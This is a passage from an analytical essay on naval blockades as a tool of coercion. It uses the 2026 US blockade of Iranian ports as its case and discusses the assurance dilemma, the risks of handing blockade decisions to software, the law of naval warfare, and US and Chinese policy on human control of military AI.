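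Coercion can fail because the target values what it would have to give up more than it fears the harm. A government told to disband its army may prefer to go short of fuel. The target may also think the threat is a bluff, or expect to be hurt even if it complies.

### When it pays to comply

A simple rule covers all of these cases. The target complies if

(*p* − *q*) × *H* > *V*.

*p* is the chance of harm if the target refuses, *q* is the chance of harm if it complies, *H* is the size of the harm, and *V* is how much the target values what the other side demands. The target's expected loss is *p* × *H* if it refuses and *V* + *q* × *H* if it complies, since it gives up *V* and may be harmed anyway.

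Suppose *H* is 100 and *V* is 50, both invented figures. While officers run the blockade, the target puts *p* at 0.7 and *q* at 0.1. The left side comes to 60, so the target complies. The government then hands the blockade to software that nobody can override. The target finds the threat more credible and raises *p* to 0.85, but it also raises *q* to 0.4 because it fears that the software won't detect its compliance. The left side falls to 45, so the target refuses.

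With these values, *p* has to exceed *q* by more than 0.5, so the more credible threat would still work if *q* stayed below 0.35. Keeping *q* that low is difficult because removing the override raises both numbers. Officials can no longer lose their nerve and let a smuggler through, but they also can't call off a boat that is chasing an obedient ship. In the Estonia surveys, the British public likewise thought automation made both defying and obeying Putin more dangerous.

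The rule is simplified in that it counts the harm as equally bad whether or not a government complies, although one that complies might lose only a few ships to software errors. It also leaves out pride and the possibility that giving in once will invite further demands.

### The assurance dilemma

An assurance is the promise that the harm will stop if the target complies. In *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (2024), the political scientist Reid Pauly argues that even severe and highly credible threats can fail when the target doubts this promise. Pauly calls this the assurance dilemma because the steps a government takes to strengthen its threat also weaken its assurance. Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank, adds that a threat without an assurance may provoke the act it was meant to prevent.

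Coercion often fails. According to *When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to Pauly's later book, American threats have succeeded 18, 29 or 31 per cent of the time, depending on the method of counting. Stronger states in general have got what they demanded in 36 per cent of cases. Strength alone evidently isn't enough, yet American National Security Strategy documents since 1987 have contained, on average, thirteen times as many threats as assurances.

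Pauly finds three reasons why targets expect harm regardless of what they do:

- **One punishment serves several demands.** South Africa's leaders concluded in the 1970s and 1980s that giving up nuclear weapons would bring no relief from sanctions, because other governments also wanted an end to apartheid.
- **More than one government can do the punishing.** Iran negotiated with six powers over its nuclear programme before 2015, but Israel, which might have attacked anyway, was not one of them.
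- **A concession reveals something new.** A government that admits to one secret laboratory may face demands about others.

Each of these problems has a remedy. The coercing government can attach a separate punishment to each demand, show that it controls anyone who might spoil the deal, or share what it already knows with the target. Britain and the United States took the last approach with Libya, privately sharing intelligence from inside the smuggling network that had supplied its nuclear programme to show Muammar Qaddafi that confessing would tell them little new.

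Pauly studied four nuclear programmes and argues that concessions followed gains in assurance more closely than gains in the credibility of threats. Saddam Hussein's recorded meetings support this. By the later 1990s, Iraq's leaders believed that no amount of compliance would lift the sanctions, and Saddam told his advisers that they could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". Iran is a partial exception, because in 2003 it scaled back its weapons work under a severe military threat although nobody had tried to reassure it. That fits the rule above, since a large enough *H* can make up for a high *q*. In the failed example, raising *H* from 100 to 120 would bring the left side to 54, and the target would comply.

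### How often blockades have won concessions

Blockades look more successful than sanctions in general, at least in the one statistical study that isolates them. *국가 제재수단으로서 평시 해상봉쇄의 효과성의 분석에 대한 연구* (Park, 2018) is a South Korean naval officer's analysis of blockade as a peacetime sanction. It covers 43 cases between 1945 and 2005, of which governments carried out 37 and only threatened six. The dataset scores how well each side did in the final settlement. By Park's count, 23 cases succeeded, 15 failed and five had no recorded outcome. Park puts the success rate at 57.9 per cent, although 23 out of 38 is 60.5 per cent. The rate for sanctions of every kind was 49.8 per cent.

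The advantage may not be real. Park counts four cases where the two sides' scores were tied as successes, but two other ties as failures. If success means the blockading side scored higher, blockades succeeded in 19 of 38 cases, or half. At least seven of the 23 successes were also against landlocked countries such as Nepal and Chad, which no navy can blockade, though Park acknowledges including some land blockades. Governments also choose their targets, so the figures partly reflect how often they blockade neighbours they expect to beat.

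Historians tend to stress how slowly blockades work. In 1911 the British strategist Julian Corbett wrote that naval pressure alone works only by exhaustion, and that it annoys neutral countries and the blockading side's own merchants so much that governments are tempted to accept peace terms "far from conclusive". Good Authority's *Yes, Iran has options, despite the U.S. blockade* (2026) quotes this passage to explain why economic coercion disappoints. It adds that a target expecting unbearable pain usually gives in early, often before the pain starts, so a target that has held out for months has probably found a way to live with the blockade. Britain's blockade of Germany in the First World War did have an effect, but PBS's *Trump likes a naval blockade but Iran presents major differences* cites the military historian Max Boot on how long such effects take, which he contrasted with President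 Trump's wish for quick results in Iran.

### The 2026 blockade of Iranian ports

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz to most shipping. Recorded crossings fell by 96 per cent between February and March, to fewer than three ships a day, according to Veetil and Vemmarath. Pakistan arranged a ceasefire in April, but talks in Islamabad failed. The United States then blockaded Iran's ports but said that ships bound for other countries' ports could pass.

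| 2026 | United States | Iran |
|---|---|---|
| 13 April | Begins the blockade | Treats American warships near the strait as a breach of the ceasefire |
| 17–18 April | Keeps the blockade after Iran reopens the strait | Declares the strait open to merchant ships, then closes it again |
| 19 April | Disables and seizes the cargo ship Touska after six hours of warnings | Launches drones at American ships, and seizes two foreign cargo ships in retaliation |
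| 17–18 June | Signs an agreement to end the war and lifts the blockade | Signs the agreement, which is to reopen the strait |
| 14 July | Resumes the blockade, six days after fighting restarts | Remains under blockade and exports what it can by other routes |
| November | Sets up a task force against smuggling by land and across the Caspian Sea, and disables more ships | Says its navy is breaking the blockade |

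The June agreement is the closest thing to a success. It came after 66 days of blockade, but also after almost six weeks of bombing. Meanwhile, Iran was coercing the United States by closing the strait. Nobody can say how much of the agreement was due to the blockade. Fighting resumed three weeks after the signing, which is close to what Corbett warned of.

The second blockade has stopped more trade but has not yet produced a settlement. American forces had turned back 130 ships since July by 5 October, according to Seapower Magazine's *CENTCOM Maintains Strict Enforcement of U.S. Blockade Against Iran* (2026), and close to 150 by 11 November, according to Israel National News' *US CENTCOM* (2026). Iranian officials disagree about the effect. The central bank's governor said in August that oil exports had effectively ceased, while Press TV's *Minister* (2026) reported the oil minister's claim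 that Iran had bypassed the blockade and kept delivering oil. Both officials had to consider how their statements would be received, and Press TV is state media.

Outside reporting is closer to the governor's account, though some exports still get through. The big crude tankers have stopped, according to the Wall Street Journal passage in Political Wire's *Iranian Oil Is Trickling Through the U.S. Blockade* (2026). But Iran still sells cooking gas to Asia, trucks oil into Iraq, unloads refinery feedstock in the United Arab Emirates and ships some oil over the Caspian. EconoTimes' *Iran Moves an Estimated 180 Energy Cargoes Around U.S. Blockade* (2026) puts the income from these routes at about $1 billion in recent months. Admiral Cooper said in October that the blockade had stopped $25 billion of crude exports. Cooper commands the operation, and the two figures cover different periods and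 goods, but they suggest that these routes replace only a small part of what Iran has lost.

The harm is clearly large, as inflation in Iran had reached 70 per cent by September. If Iran still refuses, it is probably because of the other terms of the rule, or because it believes the pain will pass. Good Authority noted in April that Iran had weathered earlier economic pressure and had more than 100 million barrels of oil afloat, most of it beyond the blockade's reach.

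The assurance is also weak, because the United States wants several things. In the spring Trump demanded a deal and an open strait. In November Central Command listed keeping the strait open and stopping weapons smuggling among its tasks. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump threatens new Iran strikes in 2027 if nuclear talks fail* reports that Trump tied further attacks to the nuclear talks and also urged Iranians to keep protesting. Iran's leaders can't easily tell which concession would end the blockade, and may suspect that Washington wants them gone. Pauly described the same problem in South Africa. Until Iranian records or memoirs appear, it will be unclear whether this problem is what keeps Iran from settling.

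As of early December, the blockade continues. Trump told Reuters on 19 November that he would discuss new strikes after New Year, adding "We've got time" (Holland (2026), in *Trump says no rush on Iran decision, looks to next year*). A week later, American forces disabled the Pacific Archer, a Palau-flagged cargo ship, after it left the Iranian port of Bandar Abbas. According to Khalil (2026), in *The Iran Blockade Moved From Warning to Enforcement This Week*, Iran's naval commander then said on television that the blockade was being broken, but offered no evidence that a ship had got through.

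These accounts contain no claim that software chose to impose the blockade, ordered an interception or decided when to lift it. The case shows what a blockade run by people can do, and that some of its problems can arise without machines making the decisions.

### Concessions a machine can't recognise

Iran made a partial concession on 17 April by reopening the strait. Trump kept the blockade, and Iran withdrew the concession the next day. People kept that blockade in place, perhaps deliberately, but software could do so by default, because an order to continue "until Iran signs an agreement" contains no instruction for responding to a partial concession.

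If the software recognises only full compliance, the target has no reason to make even a small concession. Suppose the target could give up something worth 20 instead of 50, and expects this to cut its chance of suffering a harm of 100 from 0.7 to 0.4. Its expected loss from the harm falls by 30, which is more than the 20 it gives up, so it makes the concession. If the software ignores partial compliance, the chance stays at 0.7 and the concession saves the target nothing. Negotiations that might have started with small steps then never begin.

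A person in charge can also change the demand. In the failed example, where the left side came to 45, diplomats could make the blockade work by reducing what they asked for from 50 to 40. They would have to learn what the target valued, usually by talking to it. If software enforces a fixed demand, the target's envoys have nobody to make an offer to unless officials are free to rewrite the order. A captain can make similar adjustments on a smaller scale. The destroyer that stopped the Touska spent six hours warning its crew, and a person who hears a confused or frightened answer can change the next warning.

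AI is better suited to estimating harm than to discovering what a government will accept. *Agentic AI orchestration of heterogeneous economic models* (Golden, Indelicato and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model connected 16 existing models of the Hormuz closure, covering oil, shipping, water and the wider economy. The language model wrote the scenarios and passed results between the economic models but produced no figures, and analysts had to approve its work at three points. In one of the economic models, the oil price rose most, by 60.5 per cent, in a long but contained closure, and by 48.4 per cent in a scenario in which war destroyed major oil terminals and desalination plants. Two shipping models gave different estimates of the loss of fleet capacity, 31.2 per cent and zero. A planner could use such a system to test guesses about *H*, but it contains no information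 about what concession Iran's leaders could survive making.

### False positions and papers

A blockade also fails if the target can get its goods through, and a machine that sorts ships can be fooled. Crews can falsify the identification signals that merchant ships broadcast, for example by using a scrapped ship's identity, and a receiver has no built-in way to verify the sender. One tanker can also transfer its oil to another at sea, and a trader can then supply papers naming a false country of origin.

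People outside a ship's crew can also fake its position. In June 2021 tracking websites showed a British destroyer and a Dutch frigate sailing towards the Russian naval base at Sevastopol while webcams showed both in port at Odesa. A blockaded government could use the same method to make a neutral ship appear to leave one of its harbours. If software sends boarding parties based on such tracks, that government can choose which neutral countries the blockading navy offends.

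In the Iranian case, some ships have used simpler methods of evasion. In April two sanctioned supertankers crossed the American line without giving a destination. Another, the Huge, stayed very close to the coasts of Pakistan and India until it reached the Strait of Malacca, according to the ship-tracking company TankerTrackers. By 20 April the United States had turned back 27 ships, and Lloyd's List had counted at least 26 that got past in either direction.

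Software should catch many false tracks faster than people can, for example by spotting impossible speeds. But the target government could study how the software picks ships to stop by sending out ships with legal cargoes and varying one feature at a time, such as the port of departure or the length of a gap in the radio signal. If the blockade stops every ship with a gap of more than six hours, smugglers will keep theirs to five. A trick that works on one copy also works on all the others until somebody changes the software.

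Random inspection would help, because smugglers would have no pattern to learn. Suppose a successful run earns a shipowner $10 million and a failed one costs $40 million in ship and cargo. The owner loses money on average if the navy catches more than 10/(10 + 40), or one in five. The navy could publish that rate without revealing which ships it would stop. This would deter owners who care about profit, but a government paying for a war may accept much heavier losses. Inspecting a fifth of the traffic would also take many cutters.

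### Bringing in other countries

A wrongful seizure can weaken coercion even if the navy apologises and releases the ship. An offended country may send escorts, which lowers *p*, or trade with the target by land, which lowers *H*. In the example with officers in charge, if outside help cuts the harm from 100 to 80, the left side drops from 60 to 48 and the target refuses.

Most ships in a modern blockade give such countries some reason to get involved. The ships that American forces disabled between July and November flew the flags of Curaçao, Mozambique, Panama, St Kitts and Nevis, and Palau. None of these is likely to fight the United States. But the crew and the cargo's owner often come from other countries than the flag, and India's shipping minister said in June that an American attack on a tanker had killed three Indians. The chatbot error that nearly led to the boarding of a Chinese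 ship could have drawn in a much stronger country.

Good Authority describes how outsiders can profit from a blockade as well as resent it. When a blockade makes Iranian oil cheap at the source and scarce abroad, anyone who can carry it across a border can sell it at a profit. Iran has seven land neighbours, and the United States would have to decide whether to risk its relations with Turkey or Russia to stop such trade. Software could trace the trucks, but stopping them would still put those relations at risk.

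### Rules for lifting the blockade

Supporters of automation have a good reply on assurance. A government could publish exact conditions for ending the blockade and let software apply them. If inspectors reported that the target's missiles had left the country, the software would lift the blockade the next morning, even if a minister or admiral objected. In the failed example, a rule that returned *q* to 0.1 would raise the left side from 45 to 75.

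Such a rule could also allow for partial concessions, letting fuel through in return for one step and machinery in return for another. This would follow Pauly's advice to separate demands. In the negotiations before 2015, Iran similarly got the United States to separate sanctions that had been tied to several issues at once.

A target could test this promise more easily than the claim that nobody can call off the boats. The government can open one port for a day after a small concession, and the target can watch its ships sail. Repeating this would build a reputation for restraint, which *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* identifies as one of the foundations of a believable assurance. A new AI system starts with no such reputation, and its owner's past conduct may count against it.

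The conditions for lifting the blockade must be verifiable. "Reopen the Strait of Hormuz" could be defined as a number of ships per day, sustained for a month, but "negotiate in good faith" has no such measure. A government that published only its measurable demands might have to lift the blockade before the others were met. The target could also reach the required number by sending empty ships back and forth through the strait.

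Very little of this requires AI. Governments have long written timetables for lifting sanctions into agreements, and officials can follow them. Software would make checking faster and might make it harder for one official to delay, but the government that owns it could still rewrite it, or lift one blockade and impose another. The United States lifted its blockade of Iran the day after the June signing, as promised, and restored it 26 days later, when the war had resumed. Libya fared worse, because Britain and the United States kept their 2003 bargain with Qaddafi for eight years and then used their air forces to help overthrow him. No rule about lifting sanctions would have prevented that.

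## What law and state policy require of whoever orders a blockade

The United States lifted its blockade of Iranian ports in June 2026 and restored it in July. The law of naval warfare requires a government to declare a blockade when it begins and to announce when it is lifted or restored. Such duties fall on states and the people who act for them, and none of the main texts provides for software that gives orders. A machine could carry out some of these duties, but others require judgements that somebody has to answer for.

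Two expert manuals set out most of the rules. The International Institute of Humanitarian Law's *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea* (1994) states what a group of lawyers and naval experts took the law to be. *The Newport Manual on the Law of Naval Warfare* (Kraska, Pedrozo and colleagues, 2023) covers the same law and adds uncrewed vessels. Neither manual is a treaty, but navies use them. Japanese and South Korean naval colleges have translated the newer one, according to the Lieber Institute's *A Map to the Second Edition of the Newport Manual*.

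### The decision to begin

Before the naval rules matter, a government needs a lawful reason to use force. The UN Charter recognises self-defence against an armed attack and action that the Security Council has authorised. The General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression lists blockading another state's ports or coasts as an example. The definition does not restrict self-defence, so a state under attack may blockade its attacker. The Charter's limits on force also apply to a quarantine.

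The International Criminal Court's statute also lists blockade as a possible act of aggression, and it applies the crime to people who can control or direct a state's political or military action. If a head of government set the conditions for a blockade and left software to monitor them, prosecutors would still treat the head of government as the suspect. The risk of prosecution is limited because the crime requires a manifest breach of the UN Charter and neither the United States nor China has joined the court.

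A tripwire is also legally weak because self-defence has to be necessary and proportionate to the attack, and a government can't judge either until it knows what the attack was. If software misclassified a collision as an attack and closed the other side's ports, the state would probably have committed an act on the General Assembly's list of acts of aggression, whatever its leaders had intended.

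### Five conditions for a lawful blockade

Once a war is under way, the San Remo Manual sets conditions for the blockade itself. Software could help meet each one.

| Condition | What software could do | What a person has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| The government declares the blockade and notifies other states | Draft the notice, send it and log who received it | Whether to commit the state |
| The blockade is effective | Count the ships that get through | Whether to go on if too many do |
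| It applies equally to ships of every flag | Compare boarding rates between flags | Whether a difference has a fair reason |
| Starving civilians is not its sole purpose, and it does them no excessive harm | Forecast shortages of food, fuel and medicine | What the purpose is, and how much harm is too much |
| The navy has reasonable grounds for stopping a ship | Collect the evidence and estimate the odds | Whether the evidence is good enough to act on |

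A declaration of blockade must give the starting date, the duration, the area and how long neutral ships have to leave. Any later change to the area needs its own declaration and notice, so software that kept moving the boundary would have to issue a new declaration each time. A computer could transmit them all, but each one restricts the ships of every neutral country, so an official with the authority to speak for the state has to take responsibility for it.

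The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law says a blockade must be effective to bind other states. The rule dates from the era of "paper blockades", when governments declared long coasts closed without having the ships to close them. Effectiveness is the easiest condition for a machine to check, because the San Remo Manual treats it as a question of fact. A navy doesn't have to catch every ship. In 1899 the US Supreme Court accepted that one modern cruiser could effectively blockade a port if it made entry dangerous. Inspecting one ship in five might deter owners who care about profit, but it would be much harder to justify as effective, since four smugglers in five would get in.

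Equal application is harder to check because software can favour ships with certain flags even if nobody programmed it to. For example, it might learn that gaps in a ship's records often mean smuggling. If ships from one small country have poor records, it may mark that country's innocent ships as suspicious three times as often as others. It is unsettled whether an unintended difference like this breaks the rule. An auditor could at least find the pattern by changing only the flag in a sample of records, much as Jensen and colleagues changed the names of countries in their benchmark.

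The rules on civilians require the most judgement. A government may not impose a blockade if its sole purpose is to starve civilians, or if the expected harm to them is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. If civilians run short of food, the blockading side must let supplies through, though it may search them and insist that a neutral party supervise their distribution. *Rule 55. Access for Humanitarian Relief to Civilians in Need*, from the Red Cross's study of customary law, describes a similar duty for any blockade that starves civilians.

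Lawyers dispute how far this protection goes. *Encirclement, Deprivation, and Humanity* (Dannenbaum 2021) notes that some question whether the ban on starvation applies to encirclement at all, especially at sea, while others read the ban very narrowly. The Newport and San Remo manuals also set different humanitarian requirements. Drew (2012) argued that existing law gives civilians too little protection, because a blockade aimed at an economy inevitably affects them as well as the army. A program that applied the law to a blockade would have to use someone's answers to these disputes.

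Software might correctly forecast that a city will run out of insulin in nine days, but it can't work out from the same data how many deaths would be excessive. Coercive blockades raise a further problem because the law requires civilian harm to be weighed against military advantage, and a concession in negotiations isn't a military advantage. A planning tool instructed to maximise pressure on a government would count civilian hardship as progress, when legally it is a harm that must be justified. Whoever writes the instructions has to know about this problem and correct for it.

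The San Remo Manual sets different standards for searching, capturing and attacking merchant ships. A warship may search a merchant ship on reasonable suspicion that it is liable to capture, and may capture a ship that it reasonably believes is breaching the blockade. It may attack only if the ship clearly resists after a warning. The Newport Manual differs from San Remo on the threshold for a search, and under an older approach a warship may search neutral merchant ships without any particular suspicion.

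San Remo doesn't define "reasonable" as a percentage. In the invented screening example above, about one flagged ship in ten was carrying contraband. Those odds might justify a search, because a navy searches ships to resolve suspicions, but they would hardly justify a capture. An officer who could have read the manifest but relied on a chatbot's summary would also have trouble defending the belief as reasonable, as the Americans who prepared to board the Chinese ship might have found. Before an attack, somebody also has to judge whether the captain understood the warning and chose to ignore it.

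### What an uncrewed vessel may do

Only warships and military aircraft may exercise a belligerent's right to stop and search merchant ships. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a warship must have a commissioned officer in command and a crew under military discipline. The Lieber Institute's *In Honor of Yoram Dinstein* recounts an online meeting on updating the San Remo Manual, at which many experts opposed counting certain uncrewed systems as warships. Without that status, such a vessel could not lawfully attack or search merchant ships.

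The U.S. Marine Corps edition of the American naval law handbook has a section on the status of unmanned systems, and the American view is that an officer and crew can do their jobs remotely. A boat that sailors steer from a ship over the horizon fits that view fairly well. It is less clear who the crew would be if the boat chose its own course and which ships to approach.

An uncrewed boat with the legal status to search a merchant ship would still have nobody to read the cargo papers, question the sailors and open containers. It could hail a freighter, film it and follow it, and the San Remo Manual lets a navy divert a merchant ship to a suitable port if searching it at sea is unsafe. A small uncrewed boat also has no room for a merchant ship's crew, which was true of submarines before the Second World War. A 1936 protocol therefore barred submarines from sinking a merchant ship before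 putting everyone on board in a place of safety, unless the ship persistently refused to stop or resisted a search.

Uncrewed craft could therefore help make a blockade effective by watching the coast and warning ships away, while crewed cutters searched them. A navy with only uncrewed craft could detect and frighten smugglers, but would have few lawful ways to deal with a captain who kept going slowly and claimed to be carrying medicine.

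### Which software American policy covers

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once a person has activated it, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before the military fields them. Supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks do not need that review.

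The directive covers a drone boat that picks a tanker and fires on it. It excludes mines and unarmed craft, so it doesn't cover a minefield across a harbour mouth or an unarmed boat that blocks the channel. It also appears not to cover software that recommends a blockade, because the software doesn't fire at anything and a person gives the order. The same seems true of a program that ranks suspicious ships for a commander, unless it forms part of a weapon system. The best-known American policy on military autonomy therefore has little bearing on most of the six decisions in a blockade.

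CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon system already covers more software than the Pentagon applies it to. The definition depends on what a system can do, and software that picks military targets and commands drones can "select and engage" just as a drone can. CSIS would count any such software as an autonomous weapon system, whether it runs inside a munition or directs a whole force. That would include a program that sent armed boats after ships by itself, but not one that advised a cabinet or one whose recommendations an officer always approved before they were carried out.

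A House committee went further in its draft of the 2027 defence bill. It would make the Pentagon write guidelines for AI, including planning software, that supports, recommends or "materially influence[s]" operational decisions about force. A tool that drafted options for a blockade would probably count as planning software. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute said the requirement would be a "big change". He contrasted AI with an ordinary planning staff, whose members have different expertise and check one another. The guidelines needn't be strict, though. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons* criticises the House draft for failing to strengthen human control over autonomous weapons.

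The Senate committee's draft is narrower in reach and stricter in content. As Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) explains, the directive's phrase about human judgement has lacked a clear definition. The committee would require that:

- operators can supervise the system, intervene and shut it down
- fail-safe mechanisms allow manual control
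- the people in charge get adequate monitoring data
- the military keeps records of which targets the system selected and why

The draft would also create a register of failures and near misses and bar AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. But it largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Neither chamber's draft had become law by early December 2026. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes a separate House bill that would write human oversight into federal law.

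A bill in Congress, Senator Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act* (2026), also reflects the idea that some decisions belong to people however good the software becomes. A summary from her office describes some command decisions as "too risky and too consequential for machines to decide". Starting a blockade could fit that description, but the bill applies the principle through three specific bans, the first of which concerns the launch of nuclear weapons.

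### A directive overdue for revision

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and required it to review the directive every year. The January 2023 version still appears to be the latest the Pentagon has published.

The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and removes what it describes as undue bureaucracy, but it also requires systems to be controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes "and take corrective action as needed". Recalling a boarding party in time would meet that definition, but so might apologising after the boarding and changing the software. Commanders remain responsible for the memorandum's obligations. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security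 AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* observes that this places accountability inside the chain of command, with no outside regulator.

In a letter to the defence secretary a week later, the Democratic senator Gallego (2026) warned that a hurried revision could shorten testing or limit commanders' ability to exercise judgement. The Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), so outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a revision had either effect.

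The Pentagon is putting far more effort into fielding such systems than into overseeing them. In January 2026, three memoranda set out an "AI-first" agenda to be carried out at wartime speed (Holland & Knight, *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, 2026). A month later, the office that oversees the responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts, according to a government audit reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). The Pentagon has also asked Congress to cut its operational testing office's budget by two-thirds, while the Senate draft would make that office responsible for testing autonomous systems.

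A new Autonomous Warfare Command is due to start work by 1 October 2027. Under a memo dated 30 November, its planners must consult Congress about the command's powers by the end of the year. According to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate existing powers to the command if there is no legislation (Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command's approved mission is to build and sustain cheap uncrewed forces on a large scale, which a navy planning a long blockade would want.

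### What China and the United States have agreed

Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC on 20 November that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

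Bessent's wording is ambiguous about which decisions need a human. In *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, Faisal (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that advanced AI makes, but also that it shouldn't be autonomous for "major military actions". A blockade of Taiwan would surely be major, but each of the hundreds of interceptions it consists of might not be. Requiring humans to be "involved" is also weaker than requiring them to decide. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

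In earlier UN papers, China said that weapons should remain under human control, but it defined unacceptable autonomous weapons very narrowly. A weapon was unacceptable only if it was lethal, ran without any human control throughout its task, could not be switched off, struck indiscriminately and expanded its own abilities by learning. A patrol boat with an off switch would therefore be acceptable. Under this definition, China could support a ban and still field nearly everything a blockade would need.

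Broader international texts cover more kinds of software but have weaker requirements. A UN General Assembly resolution of December 2024 affirms that international law applies to military AI throughout its life cycle. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, expressly includes software that helps defence leaders make decisions, so it would cover software that advises on a blockade. The declaration is not binding, and China has not endorsed it. Neither the United States nor China signed the declaration on military AI that other governments adopted at a summit in Spain in February 2026.

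### Can anyone define and verify human control?

These texts reflect a dispute over whether "human control" means anything that one government could check in another. The dispute matters for blockades because a target that doubts the blockading state's control may also doubt its promises.

Sceptics can start by pointing out that the key terms are unsettled. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that governments have no agreed international definition of lethal autonomous weapons, and Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* says that people routinely confuse the categories. American policy calls for "appropriate" judgement, partly so that the standard can vary with the weapon and the situation. An officer who approves forty boardings in an hour has formally exercised control, but the evidence on how people review a machine's output suggests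 that this control may be little more than a formality.

The sceptics also argue that nobody could verify human control, even if it were precisely defined. Inspectors can count missiles in satellite images, but human control would be as hard to prove as the claim that nobody can call off the boats, and for the same reasons. A navy could also switch from approval to automatic mode mid-crisis. An unverifiable promise of human control could be worse than none if only the honest side kept it. The Soviet Union ran a vast secret programme in breach of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no means of verification.

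Those who think control can be defined reply that law has never needed direct access to a commander's thoughts, because courts judge what officers knew and did from orders, logs and witnesses. The Senate committee's list turns a vague phrase into features a tester can check: whether the stop command works, whether the operator gets the data in time, and whether the record shows why the system chose a particular ship. Its register of near misses would provide evidence about how systems are used as well as how they are designed. Such checks work best inside one country, where an inspector can see secret material and a legislature can withhold money.

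They also answer that partial evidence can still be useful for verification between rivals. Under an incidents agreement like the one Horowitz proposes, other states would have reason to suspect a state whose craft repeatedly behaved out of pattern. Each side can cite even an oral understanding, such as the one Bessent described, when the other's boats violate it.

The sceptics are right about a promise made for a missile battle, which would end before anyone could ask who had fired, but they are less convincing about a blockade, because much of it happens in front of witnesses. The government has to declare it, merchant crews can record radio warnings, and neutral sailors are present at every boarding. Under American naval procedure, the boarding officer already signs an entry in the merchant ship's log. A navy could add the time of the order and the rank of the officer who approved it,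 and shipowners of many countries would soon hold thousands of these entries. An officer could still approve boardings without thinking, but if logs from ships in the Taiwan Strait showed that one lieutenant had approved thirty in ten minutes, neutral governments would have specific evidence for a complaint.
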